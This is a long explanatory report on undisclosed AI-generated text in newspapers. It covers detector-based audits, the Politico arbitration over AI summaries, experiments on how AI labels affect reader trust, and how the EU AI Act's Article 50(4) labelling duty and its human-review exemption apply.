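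They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classified 5.2 per cent as AI-generated, 3.9 per cent as mixed (9.1 per cent together) and the rest as human-written. "Mixed" means that some passages looked human and others looked like AI. An article could be labelled mixed if a reporter had a chatbot polish her draft, or if she gave it an outline and then touched up the result, so mixed articles could be AI-assisted or AI-generated text in the sense used here.

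The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* says that four of its seven researchers worked for Pangram. The company benefits if people believe that its AI detector works and that newspapers publish a lot of undisclosed AI text. However, the team compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. GPTZero gave the same result for 98 per cent of the articles Pangram had classified as human-written and 78 per cent of those it had classified as AI-generated. Pangram also flagged almost no articles from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as expected of an accurate detector.

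The 9.1 per cent average covers large differences between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. A minority of heavy users pulled up the average for the smaller papers, half of which had a share below 3 per cent. Ownership also seems to matter a great deal. The share was 20.9 per cent at Boone Newsmedia's papers and 13.4 per cent at Advance Publications' papers, but below 2 per cent at several other chains.

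Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7 per cent. Science and technology came next at 16.1 per cent, and the rate for health was 11.7 per cent, although these articles need more judgement than a forecast does. The rate was 8 per cent for articles in English and 31 per cent for those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Machine translation does not seem to explain this gap, because when the researchers had an AI model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram tended to flag fewer of them after translation than before.

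Flagged articles can still contain real reporting. Among those with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76 per cent contained a long quotation that Pangram classified as human-written, so many reporters had probably gathered real material and used software to write it up. Other flagged articles contained mistakes that newspaper staff could easily have caught. The Advocate-Messenger published a history of itself, classified by Pangram as AI-generated, which said the paper appears in print five days a week when it actually appears twice a week.

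### Five notes in a hundred

Pangram can detect AI-generated text but not disclosures, so the researchers looked for those by hand. They took 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated, each from a different newspaper, and searched each article and the newspaper's website for any mention of AI. They left out articles classified as mixed because a publisher could argue that the AI use in them was too minor to disclose.

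Five articles disclosed AI use, all of them about the weather or the environment, such as forecasts and air quality alerts. Of the 100 newspapers, seven had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 91 had no public policy on AI.

Five of the seven newspapers that allowed AI under a published policy had disclosed using it, compared with none of the 91 without a policy. The sample is small, and the difference doesn't prove that writing a policy makes a newspaper more open, because publishers who already intend to be open are probably the ones who write policies. The two newspapers that banned AI, the New York Post and the Michigan Daily, had each published an article that Pangram flagged.

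The 5 per cent figure could be too low if the detector wrongly flagged human-written articles, which would have nothing to disclose. But even if GPTZero was right every time the two detectors disagreed, and only 78 of the 100 articles were AI-generated, five disclosures out of 78 would still be only about 6 per cent.

The sample might also miss publishers that put notes on many articles, because it counted each newspaper only once. Advance Publications uses AI for about three-quarters of its weather stories, and Oregon Live's note suggests that the company labels at least some of them. But weather stories made up less than 1 per cent of all the articles, and even if every AI weather story in the country had a note, those stories would be only about 2 per cent of the flagged articles.

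Publishers seem to label AI use where it is least controversial. Readers have seen automated weather forecasts for years, and few care who wrote them, so a newspaper risks little by disclosing AI use there. Disclosing it in a health story or an obituary would be riskier, and Russell and colleagues found no disclosures on such articles.

### Columnists, guests and veterans

The large national newspapers do well in these figures, but less well on their opinion pages. Russell and colleagues examined 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of those published in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7 per cent of other articles in the same papers. The share for opinion articles was 0.1 per cent in 2022.

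Guest writers, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates, wrote most of the flagged opinion articles, while several of the papers' regular columnists had almost none. Nearly all of the flagged opinion articles mixed human and AI writing, so a guest may have written a draft and asked a chatbot to improve it, or the guest's assistant may have done so without mentioning it. The editors may not have known. A newsroom's rules cover its staff but not outside contributors, as Business Insider discovered with Margaux Blanchard.

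Quotations cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Pangram judged one Calexico Chronicle article to be human-written except for a quotation about a school grant, which the reporter had probably copied in good faith from an AI-generated statement. A rule that covered every AI-generated sentence in a newspaper would make reporters responsible for their sources' use of AI.

The researchers also followed ten reporters, nearly all of them veterans, with at least three flagged articles each. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT, 15.7 per cent in 2023, 36.1 per cent in 2024 and 40.4 per cent in 2025. For the most prolific of them, the 2025 figure was 90.1 per cent. None of the ten told readers they used AI, and none answered the researchers' emails. Because they were chosen for their flagged articles, these figures can't be applied to reporters in general. They do show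 that a reporter can start using AI heavily under the same byline, and even longtime subscribers have no way of noticing.

### Since the summer of 2025

The 9 per cent figure is now more than a year old. The team has since added articles published up to 12 June 2026 to its website, AI News Audit (2025), and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram, but it did not announce a new overall share in the update. The share has probably risen, given how quickly the ten reporters changed their habits.

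Estimates from other countries vary widely. Ozdemir (2026), in *From Perceptions To Evidence*, trained a detector on 3,600 Turkish articles, some written by people in 2021 and the rest rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of each newspaper. Ozdemir ran the detector on more than 3,500 articles that three large Turkish outlets published between 2023 and 2026, and estimated that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5 per cent of them.

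This is weaker evidence than it appears. The detector was about 97 per cent accurate in testing, so it would wrongly flag roughly 3 per cent of articles even if people had written them all, and the result could have occurred with no AI use at all. The share also stayed about the same from year to year, which fits a constant error rate better than newsrooms adopting a new tool. Turkish newspapers do use AI, though. In January 2026 one of them printed a line-up for the football club Fenerbahçe that included players who had already left, and ChatGPT gave Ozdemir almost the same team.

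Сергеева, in *Каждая пятая статья в российских СМИ содержит признаки ИИ*, reports that 18 per cent of articles in Russian media show signs of AI. These articles had fewer than half as many direct quotations as human-written ones. Reporters usually get quotations by calling people, so if the quotation figure is right, readers of undisclosed AI articles are getting less reporting as well as not being told that AI was used.

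None of these studies measured how often people come across a label. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that an average of 24 per cent of survey respondents across nine countries said they had seen a label in the past week stating that content was made with AI. This is consistent with the American audit, because people can see AI labels fairly often and still read a good deal of unlabelled AI text. Someone who looks at hundreds of posts and articles in a week needs to see only one label to answer yes, and that label could have been on a video.

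Readers usually hear about unlabelled AI text when it goes wrong. The British trade magazine Press Gazette keeps a running list of such cases, which Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, calls a tracker of "scandals and mistakes". A competent but undisclosed AI-generated article would not appear on the list.

### Who can hold a publisher to its own rule

The strength of a voluntary rule depends on who can complain when a newsroom breaks it. Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild objects that newsrooms can change their guidelines at will, so his union has put AI rules into employment contracts. A dispute at Politico, the American political news site, shows how these contract rules work and how little they concern readers.

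Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice, and to negotiate in good faith, before introducing AI tools that would materially change their work or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used for newsgathering to meet Politico's own ethical standards and to have human oversight. Politico could once have ignored or rewritten those standards at will, but now the union could take a breach of them to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides agree to accept.

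In an early test of the contract, Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" at the top of its homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024. The union filed its first grievances that month, but the feature returned for the vice-presidential debate in October. Politico also offered paying subscribers a Report-Builder, which generated policy reports of about 500 words with headlines and citations to articles by named journalists.

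Politico's management argued at the hearing that the normal editorial standards did not apply to experimental AI tools, according to a Nieman Lab account relayed by Roush (2025) in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*. The argument has some merit, since any company needs room to try things out. But Politico published a summary at the top of its homepage on the night of a debate. Readers saw it under Politico's name, and nothing about its position would have suggested that lower standards applied.

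The arbitrator rejected the argument on 26 November 2025. According to the union's account, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025), he found that nobody had edited the summaries and that Politico had not corrected their factual errors. The Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors" and had gone to subscribers without editorial review. He accepted that AI is the better choice for speed if a publisher is willing to give up accuracy and accountability, but concluded that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match people on accuracy or reliability. Ponsford (2025) reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* that American journalists launched a national campaign, News Not Slop, at the same time.

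The ruling left open what Politico had to do. After several more months of negotiation, the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to the union's announcement, NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026). No house policy in this section has had such an effect. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, who opposes New York's labelling bill, also thinks union contracts have produced the most robust AI rules in newsrooms, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative.

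But the case has clear limits as a way to enforce disclosure. The arbitrator ruled on notice, negotiation and human oversight, and the union's summary of the contract mentions no duty to inform readers. A contract could include one, but unions negotiate for their members, who worry mainly about their jobs and their names. The Sacramento Bee's reporters won the right to keep their bylines off AI text, which protects them from blame but doesn't require the paper to explain itself. Politico subscribers who received faulty reports had no part in the case. The ruling also came more than a year after the first grievance, too late to be useful to people who had read the convention summaries.

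Readers can complain to press councils, but the councils have limited powers. A Swiss reader can complain that a newspaper broke the Press Council's guideline on labelling AI material. If the council agrees, it publishes its finding but cannot impose a fine. In Britain, IPSO's contracts with its members allow it to order them to print corrections. It deals with AI mainly through its code's rule on accuracy, so a reader who finds an unlabelled but accurate AI-generated article has little basis for a complaint. The Guardian has not joined IPSO and handles complaints itself, so no outside body judges whether it keeps its promise to be open about significant AI use.

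The United States has no national press council. American readers can complain about AI use by writing to the editor or cancelling a subscription, but they first have to find out that AI was involved. Most of the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked by hand had no published AI policy for readers to cite in a complaint.

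## What do readers learn from AI labels?

Few AI-generated newspaper articles carry a label, so researchers have mostly had to write their own and test them in experiments. The results are easy to misread because "the effect of a label" can mean at least four things: whether readers notice the label, whether they understand it, whether they trust the article or its publisher less, and whether they get better or worse at judging the article's accuracy. The last would have mattered most to someone reading CNET's explainer on compound interest, but researchers have mostly measured trust.

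### One line or a paragraph?

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues compared short AI labels with detailed ones. They recruited 40 people on a research campus and had ChatGPT write two versions of each of six news stories about politics and lifestyle, one with small changes and one largely new. Each participant read four articles without labels and then eight with them. One group saw only one-line labels, and the other saw only detailed ones.

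The one-line label on the largely new articles read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed label described the tool as "responsible for drafting substantial portions of the content", said human editors had reviewed the final version, and gave an address for reporting errors. The one-line label on the lightly changed articles mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed label listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, and said a human journalist had approved everything.

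Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, which gave a trust score between 3 and 15. They could spend a token to see an article's source, and at the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional publisher.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score, political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
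| Trust score, lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line label made no real difference to trust. The detailed label lowered it for lifestyle articles only. Subscriptions fell most, to 22 per cent, when largely AI-written articles carried a detailed label. That was four of 18 readers, so three more subscribers would have closed more than half of the gap.

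The rise in source-checking is harder to interpret. Everyone read the unlabelled articles first, and the researchers let participants believe that they had a limited number of tokens. Participants therefore had reason to save tokens early and use the rest at the end, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article. More participants cited interest in the topic as a reason for checking than cited trust.

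Comparing the two labelled groups avoids this problem, but their labels differed in more than length. "An extra layer" suggests a final polish, while the detailed label for the same articles describes AI helping with the structure and the facts. Readers who saw the detailed label may have trusted the articles less because they learned that AI had done more. That would be a reasonable response, and wouldn't show that detail itself lowers trust.

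In a June 2026 position paper, Prajod nevertheless argued from this experiment that both kinds of label fail. Readers of a one-line label learn that AI was involved but not how, and then search the text for signs of it. A detailed label provides the missing information but lowers trust. Readers may also scroll past it and assume from its length that the publisher is being open.

The evidence for the gap comes from eye tracking of 30 of the participants as they read. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with one-line labels spent about 19 per cent longer looking at the page than people with detailed labels, and their eyes made 18 per cent more jumps. Reading a single line of text can't account for that much extra looking. Several participants also found the short labels ambiguous, and one doubted that their mother would know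 what an AI "layer" was.

But an eye tracker records only where people look and for how long. Readers of the one-line label may have been looking for machine-written sentences. Readers of the detailed label may also have lost interest and started skimming, which would fit their reluctance to subscribe.

Prajod's other claim, that detail lowers trust, conflicts with a much larger experiment. Trusting News, an American journalism organisation, ran it with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota and reported it in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* (2025). They showed 3,995 people a news story with no label, a label stating that no AI was used, or one of four labels about AI use. The shortest of these stated only that AI was used. Each of the others added one detail to the previous label: first how AI was used, then that a human had reviewed the result,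 then why AI was used. Confidence in the news organisation rose as the label grew longer, but even with the longest label it stayed below the level with no label.

This experiment had more than a hundred times as many participants, so it is the better guide to whether detail helps. The two results may also be compatible, since detail could reassure readers when it reveals a smaller role for AI than they had imagined and put them off when it reveals a larger one.

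### Who notices?

Prajod and colleagues put the label at the top of each article and told participants to read it first. Six of the 40 still missed or skipped at least one label, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The trust scores come from people who had read the labels in a quiet room with a researcher nearby, and newspaper readers will miss far more of them.

Trusting News and Toff tested label placement in a second experiment, with 2,008 people and real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info. More than 80 per cent of participants noticed a label in the sidebar or at the foot of the article. Only 44 per cent noticed one that appeared when they hovered over an icon, and for translated articles only 26 per cent did. Survey participants had reason to pay attention, so an even smaller share of CNET's readers probably found the note behind "CNET Money Staff".

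In the earlier experiment, longer labels were also easier to notice. Outside a laboratory, a short label may therefore appear to damage trust less than a long one partly because fewer people notice it.

### A small penalty, found repeatedly

Before studying label length, researchers spent several years on the simpler question of whether any mention of AI makes people more sceptical. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran their first experiment on nearly 2,000 Americans in 2023. Each participant saw 16 headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. In each half, ChatGPT wrote some of the headlines, and the rest came from journalists or from people whose claims fact-checkers had examined. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them.

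The label "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered these ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points. The label "False" lowered them by 9.33 points, so people did not treat the two as equivalent. The AI label lowered ratings by about as much when the researchers deliberately attached it to headlines written by people. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the originals.

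Toff and Simon found a similar result with whole articles. In *Or they could just not use it?*, they had 1,483 Americans each read one of three stories written by software from the start-up HeyWire AI. The stories were about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and a criminal investigation of President Biden's son Hunter. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the fictional publisher was 5.9 without an AI label and 5.5 with one. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly changed. Readers seem to have trusted the publisher less for using AI, without finding anything wrong with the article.

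Listing the story's sources removed most of this penalty. The notes at AP and Oregon Live name the supplier of the data, so they may reassure readers more than a note that mentions only software.

Both experiments used volunteers from an online research panel, who tend to be younger and more at ease with technology than the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) addressed this weakness by using a random sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, the participants saw an article about universal basic income laid out like the BBC's website. For half of them, it ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

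The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. With all scales converted to 0–100, the drop is about four points here, four in Toff and Simon's measure of trust, and two to four in Altay and Gilardi's accuracy ratings. The penalty is small but quite consistent, although Toff and Simon found it in trust and not in accuracy.

Wang and colleagues had also given half their sample a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. Based on their figures, the label appears to have lowered scores by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by only 0.08 among those who had. Part of the drop may therefore have come from surprise. More than half of the people they asked in 2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the same label might lower scores less today.

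Research outside journalism gives less reason to expect the penalty to fade. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) covers work from communications to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Reimann said the effect held even among people who knew AI well and used it often. These drops are larger than those for news, perhaps because students and clients expect a specific person's work, while readers of a fictional news site have no particular expectations.

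Labels have had even less effect on persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels. Similarly, the label in the British experiment slightly reduced people's interest in universal basic income but not their support for it.

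### When lower trust is the right response

Researchers often call the fall in trust a "dilemma" or an "unintended consequence" of disclosure. It is a problem for a publisher that wants to keep its subscribers, but it is a problem for readers only if the text deserved their trust. CNET had to correct more than half of its AI-generated articles, so readers who trusted them less because of a label would have been better off. But a label on a weather forecast that an editor has checked against official data might make people doubt it without good reason.

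A useful label would lower trust in bad articles more than in good ones. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, which offers a rough test of this, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale when neither had a label. The AI label lowered both ratings by about 0.2 points, so the gap did not change. The label "False" lowered the ratings of false headlines alone, by 0.58 points, which widened the gap. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports a similar contrast in its review of research on social media, where labels about possible harm discouraged people from sharing misinformation more than labels about AI alone did.

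The test puts AI labels at a slight disadvantage, though. Altay and Gilardi made half of the AI-generated headlines true and half false, the same split as the human-written ones, so knowing which were AI-generated could not help anyone tell true headlines from false ones. Outside the experiment, text that nobody has reviewed may well contain more errors, and a label would then be a useful clue. None of these experiments measured that, or tested whether a label helps people find a mistake like CNET's $10,300 in a full article.

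### Do readers think nobody checked the text?

Altay and Gilardi suspected that people were reacting to something not stated in the label. In a second experiment in March 2024, they showed about 3,000 Americans and Britons headlines labelled "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" and gave some participants a definition of the label.

| What participants learned about "AI-generated" | Effect of the label on ratings (six-point scale) |
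|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its style | None detected |
| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | None detected |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

Participants who were given no definition of "AI-generated" reacted almost exactly like those who were told that AI did everything. When the researchers asked what the term meant, participants also agreed most strongly with "AI wrote the whole article". This is good evidence that readers assume full automation, because the experiment was large and the definitions were assigned at random. However, the effects are small, and among Americans only the mildest definition made a clear difference.

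The evidence that readers assume nobody checked the text is weaker. None of the definitions mentioned a check before publication, and an editor can review an article written entirely by AI, as happens at Business Insider. Toff and Simon's experiment doesn't settle the matter either. They adapted their label from HeyWire's description of its software as creating content "without any human prompting required" (quoted in Altay and Gilardi), so their readers hardly needed to assume that people weren't involved.

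A promise of human review seems to restore only some of the lost trust, which suggests that readers' main worry is not a lack of checking. Trusting News also surveyed readers of real articles from 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. A journalist had reviewed the AI-assisted material in every case, and most of the labels mentioned this. Of the respondents, 42 per cent said the label made them less likely to trust the story, compared with 30 per cent who said more likely. The respondents had chosen to follow a link to a survey about AI, so people with strong feelings are probably overrepresented.

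Readers may not have believed the promise of human review. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, the label on the largely new articles also promised review by human editors, but the publisher was fictional and the researchers had only cut ChatGPT's text for length. Neither the participants nor CNET's readers could have known whether the promised review had taken place.

Readers may also object to AI use for reasons that checking the text can't address. Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) found that people who disclosed AI use seemed less authentic, less committed to their work and less normal in how they worked. A reader with these objections could accept that every fact in an article is correct and still think less of the reporter. This might explain an odd result from Trusting News. Labels about using AI to transcribe interviews or analyse documents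 lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount, while the drop for AI-written first drafts was not significant. If readers were only judging the risk of unchecked text, AI drafting should have worried them more.

A clear definition can remove the assumption that AI did everything, at least in an experiment. Altay and Gilardi explained the term before showing any headlines, asked a question to make sure people had understood, and then repeated the explanation, but a newspaper can't test its readers' understanding before they see the news.

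### Do readers think unlabelled text is human?

Labelling some AI-generated text could make unlabelled AI-generated text more credible. Research on fact-checking has found that warnings on some stories can lead people to believe false stories that carry no warning. For AI labels to have a similar effect, readers would have to assume that a person wrote the unlabelled text and trust it more for that reason.

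The evidence that readers assume unlabelled text is human-written is indirect. Altay and Gilardi compared their results with an older experiment in which human-written headlines were labelled as such. The penalty for AI was about the same size in both, which suggests that readers already assumed unlabelled headlines were human-written. Trusting News found the same pattern with news stories, as confidence was highest when a story had either no label or a label stating that no AI was used. However, almost all the participants interviewed by Prajod and colleagues believed that journalists already use AI. These participants were campus readers who knew the technology well, and they may have believed this about journalism in general while still assuming that a particular unlabelled article was written by a human.

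Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling some headlines as AI-generated makes unlabelled headlines more credible, and found no evidence that it does. In their second experiment, they told participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, so a missing label implied that a person had written the headline. Unlabelled headlines gained 0.04 points on the six-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the margin of error makes a gain of much more than 0.1 unlikely. In one version of their first experiment, half of the AI-generated headlines had no label, and those headlines did not gain credibility either.

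This is fairly strong evidence about how people respond when they look at 10 or 16 headlines for a few minutes, but it can't show what they would assume after years of seeing labels on only some articles. Readers can also be misled about who wrote an unlabelled article without trusting it more. A reader who assumes that the 95 undisclosed articles in the American audit were human-written is probably wrong about most of them.

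Labels do not seem to make people suspicious of everything else. Altay and Gilardi found no loss of trust in news in general, and Wang and colleagues found no increase in concern about misinformation.

### Wanting labels and punishing them

Most people say they want AI labels. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94 per cent of people wanted journalists to be open about their use of AI. In Toff and Simon's experiment, 81 per cent of participants who had not seen an AI label wanted a notice, as did 84 per cent of those who had. Of the participants who wanted a notice, half favoured a byline crediting the AI and 78 per cent favoured an explanatory note. Of the 34 readers in the Dutch laboratory study, 24 wanted governments to regulate disclosure in news, although five of the 24 doubted that anyone could enforce the rules.

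These answers are compatible with the experiments, in which people trusted labelled articles less. People who dislike AI-generated news need labels the most, so that they can avoid it. About 60 per cent of Altay and Gilardi's first group of participants expected AI labels to make them less willing to believe or share a headline, but a large majority supported the labels.

Many readers want AI-generated articles labelled, but few newspapers label them. A plausible reason is that a publisher that discloses AI use loses a little trust, while a rival that keeps quiet loses none unless somebody finds out. Being found out damages trust more than disclosing does, as Schilke and Reimann warn in an article for the University of Arizona, but it is also much less likely. A legal duty to label could remove the advantage of keeping quiet, but probably not the loss of trust from disclosing. According to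 *Unspectacular Feed*, the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* showed that loss under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure.

Nobody in these experiments cancelled a real subscription, and most of the publishers were fictional. People may be more forgiving of a newspaper they have read for 20 years, or feel more let down by it. Two participants in the Dutch study said that who was disclosing mattered more to them than what the label contained. Participants in the studies saw only a handful of labels in one sitting, so the results don't show whether the hundredth label would still lower trust or even be noticed. Six of the Dutch participants thought readers would skip detailed labels, and some compared them to cookie banners.

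### What readers would design

Prajod and colleagues also asked participants what an ideal label would look like. Twenty-two preferred the detailed label, even though it had lowered trust, and 11 preferred the one-line label. Fifteen suggested a short label that readers could expand into a longer explanation.

This is the most promising of their ideas, provided that the short label is always visible. Readers had to go looking for the hover labels in the Trusting News experiment. A visible line about AI drafting, with the sources and the editor's name one tap away, would avoid that problem without interrupting most readers. Nobody has yet tested whether it would also avoid the loss of trust.

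Prajod drew up five other designs from the interviews. One highlights the key steps in a detailed label so that readers can see them at a glance. Another replaces labels on individual articles with a statement about how the whole publication uses AI. This would spare readers much repetition, but they could no longer tell which articles the statement applied to, as with L'Express's ban. A third is a stamp for responsible AI use, like the badge on organic food. Somebody would have to inspect newsrooms and decide which ones deserve the stamp.

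A label for articles made without AI would help readers who want to avoid AI, and they would have less to guess about articles with no label. Publishers would gain little from the label if the Trusting News result holds, since readers had about as much confidence in them when they said "no AI used" as when they said nothing. Publishers would also have to be sure the label was true, including for guest columns and quotations.

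The last design is a bar showing, for example, 70 per cent human and 30 per cent AI. A few participants asked for percentages, but the bar looks more precise than it is because the shares depend on what is measured. If a reporter spends a week on interviews and a chatbot writes up her notes in ten seconds, the AI share could be close to zero by effort and close to 100 per cent by wording.

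## When does EU law require a label on AI-generated text?

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher can leave the label off if a person reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption does not depend on how much of the text AI wrote, so an article written entirely by a chatbot may need no label if it meets both conditions.

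The Act covers the labelling of AI-generated text in only two sentences. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities have little else to work with until a case reaches the Court.

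### Who has to label

The duty falls on the deployer. When a newspaper's editors use AI to cover current events, the deployer is the newspaper, not the individual journalist, even if a freelancer operates the tool on its behalf. A company outside the EU is also a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will use the output. The Commission thinks that posting a deepfake (a realistic but false AI-made image, recording or video) on the open internet is enough to meet this condition. Posting text presumably is too, so the rule may apply to an American site with European readers.

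Companies that only pass on other people's AI content, such as social media platforms, are not deployers. A newspaper that prints a guest column that a senator's office drafted with a chatbot might not be a deployer either, because it had no say in the use of AI. The senator's office would then be the deployer, though an editor's review of the column would normally remove the need for a label.

Private use falls outside the Act. The European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that use becomes professional once a person regularly earns money from it. In its May draft of the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) took the view that nobody who publishes the kind of text Article 50(4) covers could claim to be acting privately. An unpaid blogger who posts AI-generated articles about local politics may therefore still fall under the Act.

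### Published, informative and of public interest

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Private emails, internal company documents and posts in small closed groups do not count. The text must also be meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so columns qualify as well as news reports.

The third test, public interest, is broad. It covers politics, public administration, the courts, fundamental rights, public security, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The European Commission gives examples of text that meets the test and text that does not, but it does not explain each one, so the reasons in the table are inferences from its definitions.

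| Text written or altered by AI | Covered? | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, on a newspaper's site, of an article about a town council decision | Yes | Local politics |
| Parts of a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease | Yes | Public health |
| Report for investors on a listed company's website | Yes | Financial information |
| Storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile | Yes | Public security |
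| Fantasy novel | No | Does not inform the public |
| Advertisement with no claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability | No | Not of public interest |
| News summary that a chatbot shows to one user | No | Not published |
| Consultant's advice to a client on following regulations | No | Not published |

Most of a newspaper's news pages pass all three tests. Recipes, lottery numbers and routine match reports probably don't, because they hardly merit public debate. EU law would probably not have required the Turkish newspaper to label the Fenerbahçe line-up it printed from ChatGPT, even though the line-up was out of date and many readers would have cared.

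The Commission also narrowed an exclusion in the final version. The May draft had excluded text with an entirely different purpose, such as entertainment. The final version excludes only short texts that do not materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. The Commission also changed the source of its example about diets from an academic paper to a lifestyle website. Such a site would now find it hard to argue that its health articles are just entertainment.

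Article 50(4) applies to text that AI "manipulates" as well as text it generates. A person can therefore write most of an article and still have to label the parts that AI changed. Providers need not mark output when their system only helps with standard editing, but the Act has no matching exception for deployers. This makes little difference to a newspaper whose editors review its articles, since that review removes the duty whether the text is AI-generated or AI-assisted. The duty may also not cover a template program such as Quakebot, which may not count as an AI system.

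### What counts as review

A text must meet two conditions to qualify for the exemption. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. The final guidelines make fact-checking a minimum requirement of human review, whereas the draft mentioned it only under editorial control.

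According to the Commission, spell-checking, grammar correction, automated review and quick approval by someone who does not engage with the content are not enough to exempt a text from labelling. Neither is having an editorial policy. In one of the Commission's examples, AI-generated articles still need a label when a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then checks only the grammar.

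Some American newsroom cases would fail this test. Politico published its convention summaries unedited, so they would have needed a label in the EU. The Quartz reporter publishes more than 50 stories a day, and if AI writes them, the reporter could hardly examine the substance of each one.

Other cases are harder, because the Commission does not specify how many facts a reviewer must check, or what to check them against. It also does not treat a missed error as proof that the review was inadequate. The fact-checking requirement is "without prejudice" to media companies' existing procedures, and companies can rely on those procedures to claim the exemption. A newspaper that normally gives short items a quick read could argue that this is its established procedure. The Commission's rejection of cursory approval suggests that a quick read is not enough, and a court may have to decide.

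The law firm Taylor Wessing sees a similar gap where the AI Act overlaps with the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that protects news organisations. The Media Freedom Act allows a media company to declare that it subjects AI-generated content to human review or editorial control. The firm thinks a company that does so is in effect also claiming the AI Act's exemption, although it remains unclear what standard of review is sufficient.

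The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off a text, though correcting a comma would presumably not count. This rule, which was not in the draft, could affect newsrooms considerably because many AI tools are used after editing. McClatchy's tool, for instance, rewrites stories that reporters have already finished. In the EU, each new version on a matter of public interest would need its own review or a label. The same applies to summaries and translations, which the European Commission exempts if a person has reviewed them.

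### Anyone can be an editor

The second condition is that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, which the Commission defines as ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers should be able to find out who it is and how to contact them, but the publisher can put these details in its website's terms and conditions. This is odd, because the Commission doesn't accept a label placed in the terms of use, since people often don't read them, yet it lets publishers use them to name whoever is responsible for an unlabelled text.

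The exemption also applies outside the press. The Commission's examples of exempt text include a research centre's blog that has gone through internal peer review, a safety warning that a public official has approved, and a sustainability report that a listed company's compliance staff have reviewed. The Commission says the exemption does not cover a self-published AI-generated book about climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

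An author who knows climate science and carefully checks her own AI-generated book could presumably claim the exemption. Neither condition requires the reviewer to be independent, so one person can be the deployer, the reviewer and the responsible publisher. People without editors can therefore publish AI-generated text without a label if they review it and take responsibility for it themselves, but otherwise the EU requires one.

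A separate exception covers law enforcement. When the law authorises police to publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat, they can do so without reviewing or labelling it.

### Where the label has to be

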